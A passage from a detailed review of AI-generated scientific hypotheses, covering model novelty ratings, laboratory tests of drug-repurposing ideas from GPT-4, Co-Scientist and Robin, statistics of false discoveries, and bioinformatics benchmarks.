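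One reason is that the models rated almost everything slightly above average. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found the same pattern on a five-point scale, where models mostly chose 3 or 4 and credited ideas with some novelty even when they had none. Models' preference for machine-written ideas is a more serious problem. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), model judges rated research questions from models as more novel than questions from real papers, while experts preferred the questions from the papers. A system that ranks its own ideas could therefore confidently overrate all of them.

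*HindSight* (2026) evaluated ideas against later publications instead of expert opinion. Among 200 ideas, those a model rated as more novel were less likely to match papers published later, with a correlation of −0.29. This doesn't necessarily mean the model judged novelty poorly, because a truly original idea is also less likely to occur to someone else soon. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons by experts between pairs of AI-generated ideas, and compared 14 models' judgments with the experts'. The models disagreed with the experts, especially about feasibility.

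Model error doesn't account for all of the disagreement. In the Chicago study, only one scientist rated a typical hypothesis, and nobody measured how well two authors of the same paper would agree. If their ratings correlated at only 0.4, a model whose ratings correlated with an author's at 0.35 would be almost as good a judge as a colleague.

The models' agreement with scientists also depends on how they are asked. Bao and colleagues first had the models score each hypothesis separately, then used the scores to choose between two hypotheses, counting ties as errors. Many of the judges did worse than chance. When asked directly which hypothesis was better, the best judge agreed with the scientist 59% to 61% of the time. But its answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question, so this improvement may not be reliable.

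Training on the scientists' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues adapted Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, into a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to whatever people prefer. On pairs it had not seen, the biology version chose the scientist's favourite 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version scored 64%, 62% and 67%. Bao and colleagues note that conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time.

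That comparison favors the reward model. The conference reviewers were judging finished papers, mostly in computer science, and two different people had to agree. The reward model had to predict one person's choice, and it saw that person's own hypotheses. Scientists rate ideas like their own as more probable and less novel, so the model could do well largely by measuring how closely an idea resembles the scientist's own. It might be useful for predicting what a particular scientist will like. If developers used it to train a generator, the generator could produce ideas that each scientist would have had anyway.

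### From ratings to the published record

Bao and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. Their software searched each abstract for claims of no effect and, on average, found none in 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in the social sciences. The share of abstracts without such claims had been falling, but it rose in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and more in medicine. The range of topics in medicine widened and then narrowed. The team concludes that AI use is suppressing claims of no effect and making research less varied.

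The timing fits, but the evidence for cause and effect is weak. Both fields had access to ChatGPT, so neither could serve as a control group. The team measured AI use by whether a title or abstract mentioned AI as a method or topic, which misses a biologist who asks a chatbot for hypotheses. Many papers published in 2023 reported studies planned before ChatGPT existed, so a rise that soon can't be due mainly to researchers using models to choose hypotheses. Scientists may instead have used chatbots to polish their abstracts and lost sentences about null results in the process. Comparing the abstracts with the results sections of the same papers would help distinguish these explanations.

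A simulation in the same study shows how the harm could arise. If *n* studies share part of their errors, with a correlation of ρ between them, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. The team assumed that full use of AI would raise the number of studies of a question from 3 to 30, but also raise ρ from 0.01 to 0.20. By this formula, the 3 studies are worth 2.9 independent ones and the 30 only 4.4. The team also assumed that AI would raise the share of null results that go unpublished from 90% to 98%. In the simulation, a field's knowledge under full automation, on a scale where 1 means no error, was 0.76 if nobody suppressed null results and 0.47 if AI suppressed them at the assumed rate. The calculation is a useful warning about shared errors, but the team chose the numbers, so it can't show that AI is having this effect.

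### What a rating says about truth

Experts can often tell that an idea is already known, contradicts solid evidence or would be impossible to test, and removing such ideas saves work. Their average ratings can also show which of two systems they find more promising, and this applies to the expert ratings that Google reports for Co-Scientist.

A rating of 9 for probability shows only that the rater is confident. To check whether such ratings are accurate, someone would have to test many hypotheses rated 9 and count how many were true. Bao and colleagues did not test the hypotheses in their survey. An author who has just done the experiments may have good evidence about a hypothesis close to the paper's own, but usually has much less about unfamiliar ones. In 1982 most experts would probably have rated the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers as improbable, and the preferences in the Chicago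 study suggest that few would have wanted to pursue it.

The second Stanford trial is the best available test of whether ratings of ideas predict results, and in it they barely did. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the researchers'. For excitement about the model's ideas, it was −0.32, although with only 24 ideas even that could be chance. The later scores were also opinions, but they came from people who had seen the results. A larger trial could reveal a modest link that this one missed, but it would take a lot of work. Testing just 43 ideas took the researchers about 4,400 hours, in a field where experiments are quick and cheap.

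## Laboratory tests of hypotheses drawn from the literature

Neither experts nor language models can reliably tell from a proposal whether it will work, so someone has to run the experiment. Three teams have tested hypotheses in the lab that language models drew from published knowledge. One team used GPT-4, another used Google's Co-Scientist, and the third used a system called Robin. They mostly looked for new uses for existing drugs (drug repurposing) and tested the drugs in vitro, on cells or tissue outside a living body.

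*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect language models to do well at drug repurposing. The evidence for a new use is often in the literature for years before anyone acts on it. Scientists understood well by 2010 that the cancer drug dabrafenib works by blocking a protein called BRAF. Researchers took another ten years to find that the drug also protects hearing, even though it does so by blocking the same protein. But they found this by screening large numbers of drugs in the laboratory, not by reasoning from papers.

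### GPT-4's drug pairs for breast cancer

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that would harm breast cancer cells but spare non-cancerous breast cells. The drugs had to be affordable and preferably approved in the United States, and each pair had to include at least one non-cancer drug. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs made up entirely of non-cancer drugs and gave a one-sentence reason for each. The team found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other researchers had tested several of the drugs individually on the same line of cancer cells.

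The team wanted synergistic pairs, meaning drugs that work better together than apart. Their software compares each combination with whichever of its two drugs works better alone at the same dose:

excess effect = effect of both drugs together − effect of the better drug alone

The synergy score is the excess, in percentage points, averaged over a grid of doses. If one drug stops 40% of cell growth, the other stops 30%, and the two together stop 50%, the excess over the stronger drug alone is 10 points.

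This definition is lenient, because two drugs that act independently should do better together than either does alone. In the example, the first drug leaves 60% of the growth and the second should leave 70% of that, or 42%, so together they should stop 58%. The combination falls 8 points short of this stricter standard, called Bliss independence, so the same measurement now suggests that the drugs interfere with each other.

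GPT-4 also chose the controls, two pairs of standard breast cancer drugs that should work and two pairs of harmless drugs that should not. The table shows the controls and the three hypotheses that scored highest in the first round.

| Drug pair | Role in the test | Synergy score |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole (fungal infections) and atenolol (high blood pressure) | Hypothesis | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin (high cholesterol) and disulfiram (alcoholism) | Hypothesis | 3.29 |
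| Dipyridamole (blood thinner) and mebendazole (parasitic worms) | Hypothesis | 2.49 |
| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 |
| Fulvestrant and palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 |
| Allopurinol and omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 |
| Diphenhydramine and cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 |

Three of the 12 hypotheses therefore beat both positive controls. Of the other nine, two scored just above zero and seven below it.

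Beating these controls is only weak evidence in favor of GPT-4's pairs. Cyclophosphamide becomes active only after the liver converts it, so it can do little to cells in a dish, and it had no significant effect on its own. Fulvestrant plus palbociclib, a combination doctors give to patients, scored lower than nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs. The score evidently measures how much the second drug adds in this test, which is a poor guide to how well a pair would treat cancer. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser if they had chosen the controls themselves. The scores are also small. By the usual rule for this software, a score between −10 and 10 means that the drugs' effects roughly add up.

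GPT-4 did better on the negative controls, which ranked 14th and last among the 16 pairs. The model could therefore tell drugs likely to affect cancer cells from drugs likely to do nothing, though this is much easier than predicting synergy.

The team then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs, this time allowing it to include drugs from the positive controls. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores. A positive score is easier to achieve than beating the controls, and five of the first 12 pairs had also scored above zero. If GPT-4 had learned nothing from the results, the second round would still have outperformed the first by at least this much about 28% of the time. The positive scores ranged only from 0.56 to 1.81, and the new pairs used only drugs from the first round. When the team asked for a third set, one of GPT-4's three suggestions was a pair that had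 already scored below zero.

The team retested three first-round pairs, and the results are better evidence that some of the effects are real. All three had positive scores again, and the score for simvastatin with disulfiram rose to 4.75. But disulfiram with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, showed more synergy in cancer cells than in non-cancerous ones in the first test and less in the second. The three did not include itraconazole with atenolol, the pair with the highest score.

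### Right pairs, wrong reasons

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues deliberately used hallucination as a source of hypotheses to test in experiments. The best-scoring hypothesis of the first round, which paired itraconazole with atenolol, had a false explanation. GPT-4 justified the pair by saying that itraconazole disrupts cell membranes. The drug does this to fungi by stopping them from making a substance called ergosterol, but human cells don't make ergosterol, as GPT-4 correctly replied when the team asked it directly.

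This doesn't show that the false belief helped. GPT-4 gave the same reason for combining itraconazole with the diabetes drug acarbose, and that pair scored −1.36. Another of its explanations relied on a drug's ability to reduce stomach acid, which can't affect cells in a dish, and that pair scored −3.06. To find out whether errors lead to useful guesses, researchers would have to test many pairs proposed for sound reasons against many proposed for unsound ones.

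This case also shows that a successful test of a prediction may not confirm the explanation behind it. The experiment supported the claim that the two drugs together slow the growth of these cells more than either alone, but it did not support the mechanism GPT-4 proposed. A scientist who used that mechanism to choose the next experiment would start from a false premise.

### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

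GPT-4 answered a prompt and left the sorting to people. Co-Scientist produces far more hypotheses than anyone could read and spends most of its computing time criticising and ranking them. Google first described it in a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published the full study in May 2026. In the version that Gottweis and colleagues tested, every agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. The system works as follows:

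1. A scientist writes a research goal, with any constraints and background papers. A Supervisor agent turns it into a plan and shares out the work.
2. The Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate between experts.
3. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards obviously flawed ideas, then searches for earlier work on the rest and splits each hypothesis into assumptions that it checks separately.
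4. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and to pair up close rivals.
5. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete two at a time. For the strongest ones it simulates a debate of several turns before picking a winner.
6. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, and the new versions have to compete with them.
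7. The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. In the standard version, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B depends on the difference between their ratings, R:

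E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E(A)), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose A has 1,400 points, B is new and has 1,200, and K is 32, a common value in chess. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and the ratings become 1,408 and 1,192. If B wins, it gains about 24 points, and the ratings become 1,376 and 1,224. Upsets change ratings more than expected results do, so a strong newcomer rises quickly without playing everyone.

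In *Co-Scientist*, Google DeepMind (2026) traces the tournament to the methods behind AlphaGo, its program for playing Go. Unlike in Go, where the rules determine who has won, a language model decides the winner in Co-Scientist. The formula does not account for whether a hypothesis is true, so one would still come first even if all of them were false.

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and found that hypotheses from later in a run had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. They interpret this as the system improving its own ideas. That may be right, but the Evolution agent builds on hypotheses the judge has rated highly, and the Meta-review agent passes reviewers' criticisms to the agents that write hypotheses, so ratings could also rise because the system is learning to match its judge's preferences. In a smaller comparison on 15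 goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses also overtook the "best guess" of the experts who had set the goals, but these were scored by the same kind of Elo tournament.

The team did test parts of the system on problems with known answers. Searching the literature helped the Reflection agent recognise old ideas. It gave published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search and 2.38 with one. It was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its reviews reached an AUC of 0.651, which means it would rate a correct answer above an incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPQA questions also have settled answers, which new hypotheses do not. Newer models would probably do better, but as the earlier ranking calculation showed, a longer list of candidates helps little when the judge is this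 weak.

For 11 of the goals, the experts who had written them also ranked Co-Scientist's output against those of three ordinary models, two from Google and one from OpenAI, without knowing which system had produced each. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 that each system would have averaged if all four were equally good. The experts rated it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the comparison is too small for reliable conclusions. Four language models also judged the outputs for all 15 goals, and each preferred Co-Scientist's, but elsewhere models' judgments of novelty and feasibility have agreed poorly with experts'.

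### Leukaemia drugs

The laboratory results are more informative than the ratings. One test, on gene transfer in bacteria, had an answer the scientists already knew. The others concern leukaemia and liver disease. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. They then chose to run laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer that is hard to treat once it returns.

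Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked drugs. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Repurposing is attractive partly because existing drugs have known safety records. Cerivastatin's record may count against it, because its manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle damage.

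Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, looked most promising. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, it reached half its maximum effect at doses as low as 2 nanomolar, far below the dose that harmed non-cancerous cells. But in an earlier phase II trial, it had done little for leukaemia patients whose cancer had mutations in RAS genes and had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it as a first treatment. In a later analysis, however, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because it interacts less with certain antifungal medicines. Gottweis and colleagues present both suggestions as successes, but the two conflict, and the later one is for patients much like those in the disappointing trial.

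The team then set the harder task of finding drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide from Co-Scientist's ranked list, and only KIRA6 worked. The table gives the dose at which KIRA6 reached half its maximum effect, so a lower number means less of the drug was needed.

| Cells | Dose of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
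| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, non-cancerous control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells, which could allow doctors to kill the cancer at a dose that spares healthy tissue. But KIRA6 harmed the control cells at a lower dose than it took to harm two of the other leukaemia lines, and at nearly the same dose as a third. The team suggests that the drug may suit leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells, such as KG-1a. This is plausible, but they formed the hypothesis after seeing the results and based it largely on one cell line.

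Gottweis and colleagues report that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect on the MOLM-13 cell line. That line was also the least sensitive to KIRA6, so the results don't clearly show that the two drugs failed.

KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already studied in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist found this earlier work and rated its own idea as only moderately novel, which seems fair. Proposing an untried drug against a known target is useful, but a specialist could do it after reading one paper.

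Such a system may be more useful for proposing drug combinations, because there are too many to test them all. The 2,300 drugs on Co-Scientist's list form about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion groups of three. Gottweis and colleagues tested seven combinations the system proposed. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells the drugs sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened one another's effects. Without results for combinations the system did not choose, we cannot tell whether seven random combinations of cancer drugs would have done any worse.

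### Liver scarring and two human choices

Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up after long-term damage, for instance from a virus or alcohol. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of Co-Scientist's work on it. Unlike the leukaemia tests, the liver study included candidates chosen by a person.

The team, led by the geneticist Gary Peltz at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes in fibrosis. These changes alter how DNA is packaged and chemically marked, which affects the genes a cell uses. Three drug targets came from the system's top-ranked hypotheses: a group of proteins called HDACs, and the proteins DNMT1 and BRD4. Peltz chose two more targets himself after reading the literature. One was EZH2, because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in mice. The other was SMARCA2/4, which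 interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers.

The researchers tested the drugs on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. They engineered the cells to glow when producing collagen, the main material of scars, and added TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring. The HDAC drug, vorinostat, and all three drugs against BRD4 prevented scarring without poisoning the tissue. The drug against DNMT1 was toxic and did not reduce scarring, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

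Two of Co-Scientist's three targets therefore succeeded, compared with neither of Peltz's two. This is the only direct comparison with human choices in any of the three projects, and it is far too small to show which chooses better. If two of the five targets would have worked whoever picked them, both would fall among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. Peltz was also only one scientist, and Google DeepMind (2026) says he picked his targets for their prominence in the fibrosis literature. Another expert, or Peltz using another rule, might have chosen better.

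Vorinostat was a less surprising candidate than the paper first suggests, because the hypothesis had already passed a test in animals, as the one about EZH2 had. Guan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the drug suppressed scar-forming liver cells in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Bringing this evidence to light was useful, since they describe it as very limited and write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat for treating liver fibrosis.

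Besides scarring, the follow-up experiments measured which genes were active in individual cells and which stretches of DNA were open for use, as Co-Scientist had recommended. Vorinostat reversed 91% of the changes that TGFβ had made to DNA packaging, while the BRD4 drug reversed 43%. Vorinostat also seemed to steer cells away from becoming scar-producers and toward a type that may inhibit scarring. These results make it more likely that vorinostat acts through the epigenome, as Co-Scientist had proposed.

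The miniature livers contain no immune cells, though, which play an important part in liver disease. The researchers also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drug prevented scars from forming, but most patients already have scars by the time they see a doctor.

### Robin and a disease of the eye

Robin comes from FutureHouse, the laboratory that built the literature agent PaperQA2. It runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice for the *Nature* papers on Robin and Co-Scientist. Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. Ghareeb and colleagues tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

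Robin started with only the name of the disease. It read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act against that mechanism. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells of the eye. Cells in this layer swallow and digest the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin's hypothesis was that drugs that increase phagocytosis would help patients.

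Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model again ranked by comparing them two at a time. The researchers tested the top five, including one combination of two compounds. They gave each to retinal cells for an hour, added beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow of individual cells three hours later. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which retinal cells naturally swallow, but the team used beads because they were available. The most promising drug was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK.

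Robin next proposed measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with Y-27632. The experiment showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats and cholesterol from cells. Robin also proposed a new list of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. Ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan use for glaucoma, increased phagocytosis more than Y-27632 did.

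The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch, the agent that analyses data for Robin, calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells. Human analysts found a 1.75-fold increase in the same experiment. Both analyses support an effect, but a more than fourfold gap is too large to ignore in a system whose main novelty is interpreting its own data. Ghareeb and colleagues explain that such analyses depend on choices about which cells to count, and that Finch can give different answers when it repeats the same task. Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus, which protects against occasional errors but not against an error that most of the runs share.

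The preprint's summary also presents the gene experiment as an explanation of how ripasudil works, but the cells had received a different drug, Y-27632. Both drugs block the same enzyme, so ripasudil may well have the same effect on ABCA1, but researchers would still need to test that.

### How obvious was ripasudil?

Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, and that Robin was the first to suggest ROCK blockers for this disease because of their effect on phagocytosis. Arguably, most of the idea was already in print. Scientists knew that phagocytosis declines with age, and further in people with macular degeneration. They had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. One paper that Robin retrieved had shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in sluggish retinal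 cells from human donors.

The hypothesis therefore has the same A-B-C form as Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, since a ROCK blocker increases phagocytosis and phagocytosis is impaired in the disease. Moving from Y-27632 to ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, was an even smaller step. Ghareeb and colleagues don't really dispute this. They describe Robin as combining insights already in the literature, and they argue, citing dabrafenib, that such combinations can go unnoticed for a decade.

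A short step can still be valuable, as with Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails, but how much credit Robin deserves for taking it remains in dispute. This can't be settled in hindsight, since almost any link looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. A fairer test would have been to ask several retina specialists to list candidate drugs before the experiment. If most of them had listed ROCK blockers, Robin's suggestion would have been routine.

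Ghareeb and colleagues call the cholesterol pump ABCA1 a possible new target for treating dry macular degeneration, but other scientists had linked it to the disease years earlier. In *An in silico model of retinal cholesterol dynamics (RCD model)*, Zekavat, Lu and colleagues (2017) included the pump in a mathematical model of how cholesterol moves through the retina in dry macular degeneration. The 2021 review *The Role of the ATP-Binding Cassette A1 (ABCA1) in Human Disease* cites genetic studies in which variants of the gene affected people's risk of macular degeneration.

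The new finding was that ABCA1 becomes more active when retinal cells treated with Y-27632 swallow beads. This is only a correlation between the gene's activity and increased phagocytosis. The drug might increase phagocytosis partly through ABCA1, or the gene might become more active because a cell takes in more material. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that increases phagocytosis might produce the same changes. Switching off the gene and repeating the test would help distinguish these explanations.

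### The missing control arm

A success rate means little unless we know how often other candidates would have passed the same test. Three of the five leukaemia drugs (60%) that experts picked from Co-Scientist's list worked. If oncologists would also have reached 60% without the system, it did not improve their success rate. If only 5% of drugs picked at random from the 2,300 would have worked, the list and the experts together did much better than chance, but it would still be unclear how much of the improvement came from each.

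Researchers could answer most of this by testing a few more groups of drugs. They could compare drugs drawn at random, drugs chosen by specialists who had the same time but no AI, drugs the system ranked highly, and drugs experts selected from the system's list. The people running the tests should not know which group a drug belongs to. The groups would also need to be much larger than in the published studies. Researchers would need about 40 drugs in each group to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 30%, assuming the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That is a lot of work, but it is feasible for simple tests on cells, which laboratories routinely run by the thousand.

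Unreported failures are harder to correct for. The published studies are fairly open about drugs that failed within each project. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues give the score of every pair, and Gottweis and colleagues name the leukaemia drugs that didn't work. But readers can't see how many whole projects failed. Google DeepMind says that researchers from more than 100 institutions helped to develop Co-Scientist, and the *Nature* paper describes laboratory results from three problems. Some of the other researchers may have only tried out the software, and others may still be working on their experiments. But if some tested its ideas without success, their results belong in any estimate of how often it is right. Ghareeb and colleagues also present Robin's hypotheses for ten other diseases to demonstrate its range, but they report no laboratory results for them.

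Results in cells also don't show that a drug will work in patients. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in early studies and then failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or didn't work. When *Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, both teams said their drugs needed further preclinical testing and clinical trials. Ripasudil has an advantage because doctors already use it in the eye to treat glaucoma. But glaucoma drugs act near the front of the eye, while Robin's proposed treatment targets cells at the back, and tests on cells in a dish can't show whether enough of the drug would reach them.

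## Hypotheses drawn from data of several kinds

The hypotheses in those laboratory tests came from published papers. A model can also look for patterns in measurements that nobody has interpreted, such as DNA sequences or gene activity. Models have found correlations this way that no paper had described. But almost all the good evidence concerns a single kind of data, and there is much less evidence that models can combine several kinds, such as genes, blood proteins and scans.

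### Ten thousand possible links

A search through a large dataset turns up false correlations in large numbers. Suppose a program tests 10,000 possible links between genes and a disease, and 100 of them are real. At the usual 5% significance level, 5% of the links that don't exist will pass by chance. Assume also that the study is large enough to detect 80% of the real links, a figure statisticians call its power. Then

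real links that pass = 100 × 0.80 = 80

false links that pass = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

The program reports 575 links, 86% of which are false. A language model can make this worse because it can write a plausible mechanism for any of the 575.

Each link has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no link. The strictest common remedy for false links, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a link needs a p-value below 0.000005 instead of 0.05. This removes nearly all the false links, but also most of the real ones.

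In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a compromise, which controls the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable rate *q*, such as 10%.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most (*k*/*m*) × *q*.
4. Report the first *k* links and drop the rest.

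In the example, 20 links pass, so the cutoff is a p-value of about (20/10,000) × 0.10 = 0.0002. The table compares the three rules, assuming that the tests are independent, their results follow bell curves and all the real links are equally strong.

| Rule | Real links reported | False links reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 80 | 495 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 18 | 2 |
| Bonferroni correction | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

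The middle rule gives a list worth following up but misses 82 of the 100 real links. Collecting more data would recover some of them, and so would testing fewer implausible links. If a model trained on the literature cut the 10,000 candidates to 1,000 and kept 80 of the real ones, the tests would find 64 real links and 46 false ones, even without a correction. This is one way a language model could improve a data search, provided that it draws up the shortlist before it is given the results.

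All these rules depend on counting every test that was run. Within seconds, an agent can try a different subset of patients, way of removing outliers or statistical model. If it tries 20 independent analyses of a link that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Human researchers are also tempted to try many analyses, and they often forget how many they tried. With an agent, somebody can at least count the analyses from the record of its code and output.

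### Fresh data and hidden causes

The best protection against chance is to test the surviving links on data not used in the search. If a second study of the same size tests the 575 links, about 64 of the 80 real ones should pass again, along with about 25 of the 495 false ones. Requiring the effect to go in the same direction in both studies halves the false ones to about 12. Real links then make up 84% of those remaining, up from 14%.

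Reserving half of the original data to test the hypothesis is cheaper than running a second study, but it reduces the statistical power of each half, which would be only about 51% in the example. The agent must also have no access to the reserved half, because data used to form a hypothesis can't also provide an independent test of it.

Neither method removes confounding, which occurs when a third factor produces a correlation between two things that don't affect each other. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that a blood marker is high in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, and the marker has no influence on it. The disease will still affect 8.2% of people with a high marker and 2.8% of people with a low one. A larger sample makes this correlation more statistically significant, and a second study will reproduce it. The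 correlation disappears only when researchers compare smokers with smokers, or change the marker and find that the disease rate stays the same.

Confounders in laboratory data are often mundane. For example, if one laboratory processed the patients' samples and another processed the healthy volunteers', any difference between the laboratories' machines will look like an effect of the disease. An agent that receives only a table of numbers may be unable to detect that the samples were processed separately.

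Combining several kinds of data increases both false positives and missing data. Pairing 20,000 genes with 1,000 image features gives 20 million possible links, and about a million of them would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if none were real. If each of four kinds of measurement is available for 70% of patients, and the gaps are independent, only 24% of patients have all four, and those patients may not be representative of the rest.

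Combining several kinds of data helps because different instruments have different errors. If a test has 80% power and a 5% significance level, a positive result multiplies the odds that a link is real by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99 (14%) after one such result, and 256 to 99 (72%) after an independent result from another kind of measurement. The second result adds much less if the same confounder affects both measurements, as smoking would affect a blood test and a lung scan.

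### Can models read biological data?

Two competent scientists may draw different conclusions from the same dataset, which complicates tests of data analysis. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to avoid this problem. Specialists wrote 99 questions about real datasets, each with an answer that doesn't depend on interpretation. For example, the model may have to identify which gene researchers had switched off in a set of cells, or which virus had infected a patient, when a separate laboratory test had already identified the virus. Most of the data are DNA or RNA sequences, but a few questions cover proteins and the small molecules that cells produce.

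Claude, a general language model, works on each question in a computing environment with standard tools. It can install more tools and download reference data, and only its final answer is graded. The question writers had to submit an analysis showing that the signal was in the data, which is easier than finding it from scratch.

Up to five experts also tried each question. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that experts solved and 23.5% of those they didn't, averaged over five attempts. Claude Mythos Preview reached 30% on the questions that no expert solved.

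These results show that a model can find signals that a small panel of specialists missed. Anthropic chose the 23 questions because the experts had failed them, so the results don't show that the model is better than specialists at hard problems in general. Opus 4.6 failed more than a fifth of its attempts at questions that at least one expert had solved, and a set of questions chosen from those failures would make the experts look better.

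Opus 4.6 was also much less dependable on the harder questions. Of the problems it solved at least once in the first group, it solved 86% in at least four of five attempts. In the second group that share was 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. A grader can pick out the one correct attempt by checking it against the known answer, but a scientist with a new dataset would have no known answer to help choose among five conflicting ones.

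Anthropic attributes many of the successes on hard questions to Claude's knowledge of molecular biology, which let it skip analyses that a person would need. When it was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on. Both would help in real research. But a model may know a tissue's typical gene activity from papers about similar data, or even the same data, so its advantage would be smaller on a biological system that nobody has described.

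CompBioBench, a similar test from Genentech and Roche, gave comparable results. Opus 4.6 solved 81% of its 100 tasks and 69% of the hardest ones. Both tests measure whether a model can recover a fact people already know. A model needs this ability to find new patterns, but the tests don't measure whether it can choose what to look for.

An analysis can also go wrong because the agent collects the wrong data. Luebbert, in *agents in biology*, reports a test in which agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use for surveillance and for designing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to assemble reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when her team gave the agents an ordinary program built to retrieve the sequences, so that the models only had to decide what data they needed.

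### An enzyme beside a row of repeats

The best-known pattern a language model has found in raw data comes from viral DNA. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result.

The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. Claude found a family of them in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. A partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. The row resembles a CRISPR array, in which bacteria store the short sequences that guide their CRISPR enzymes to a target. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

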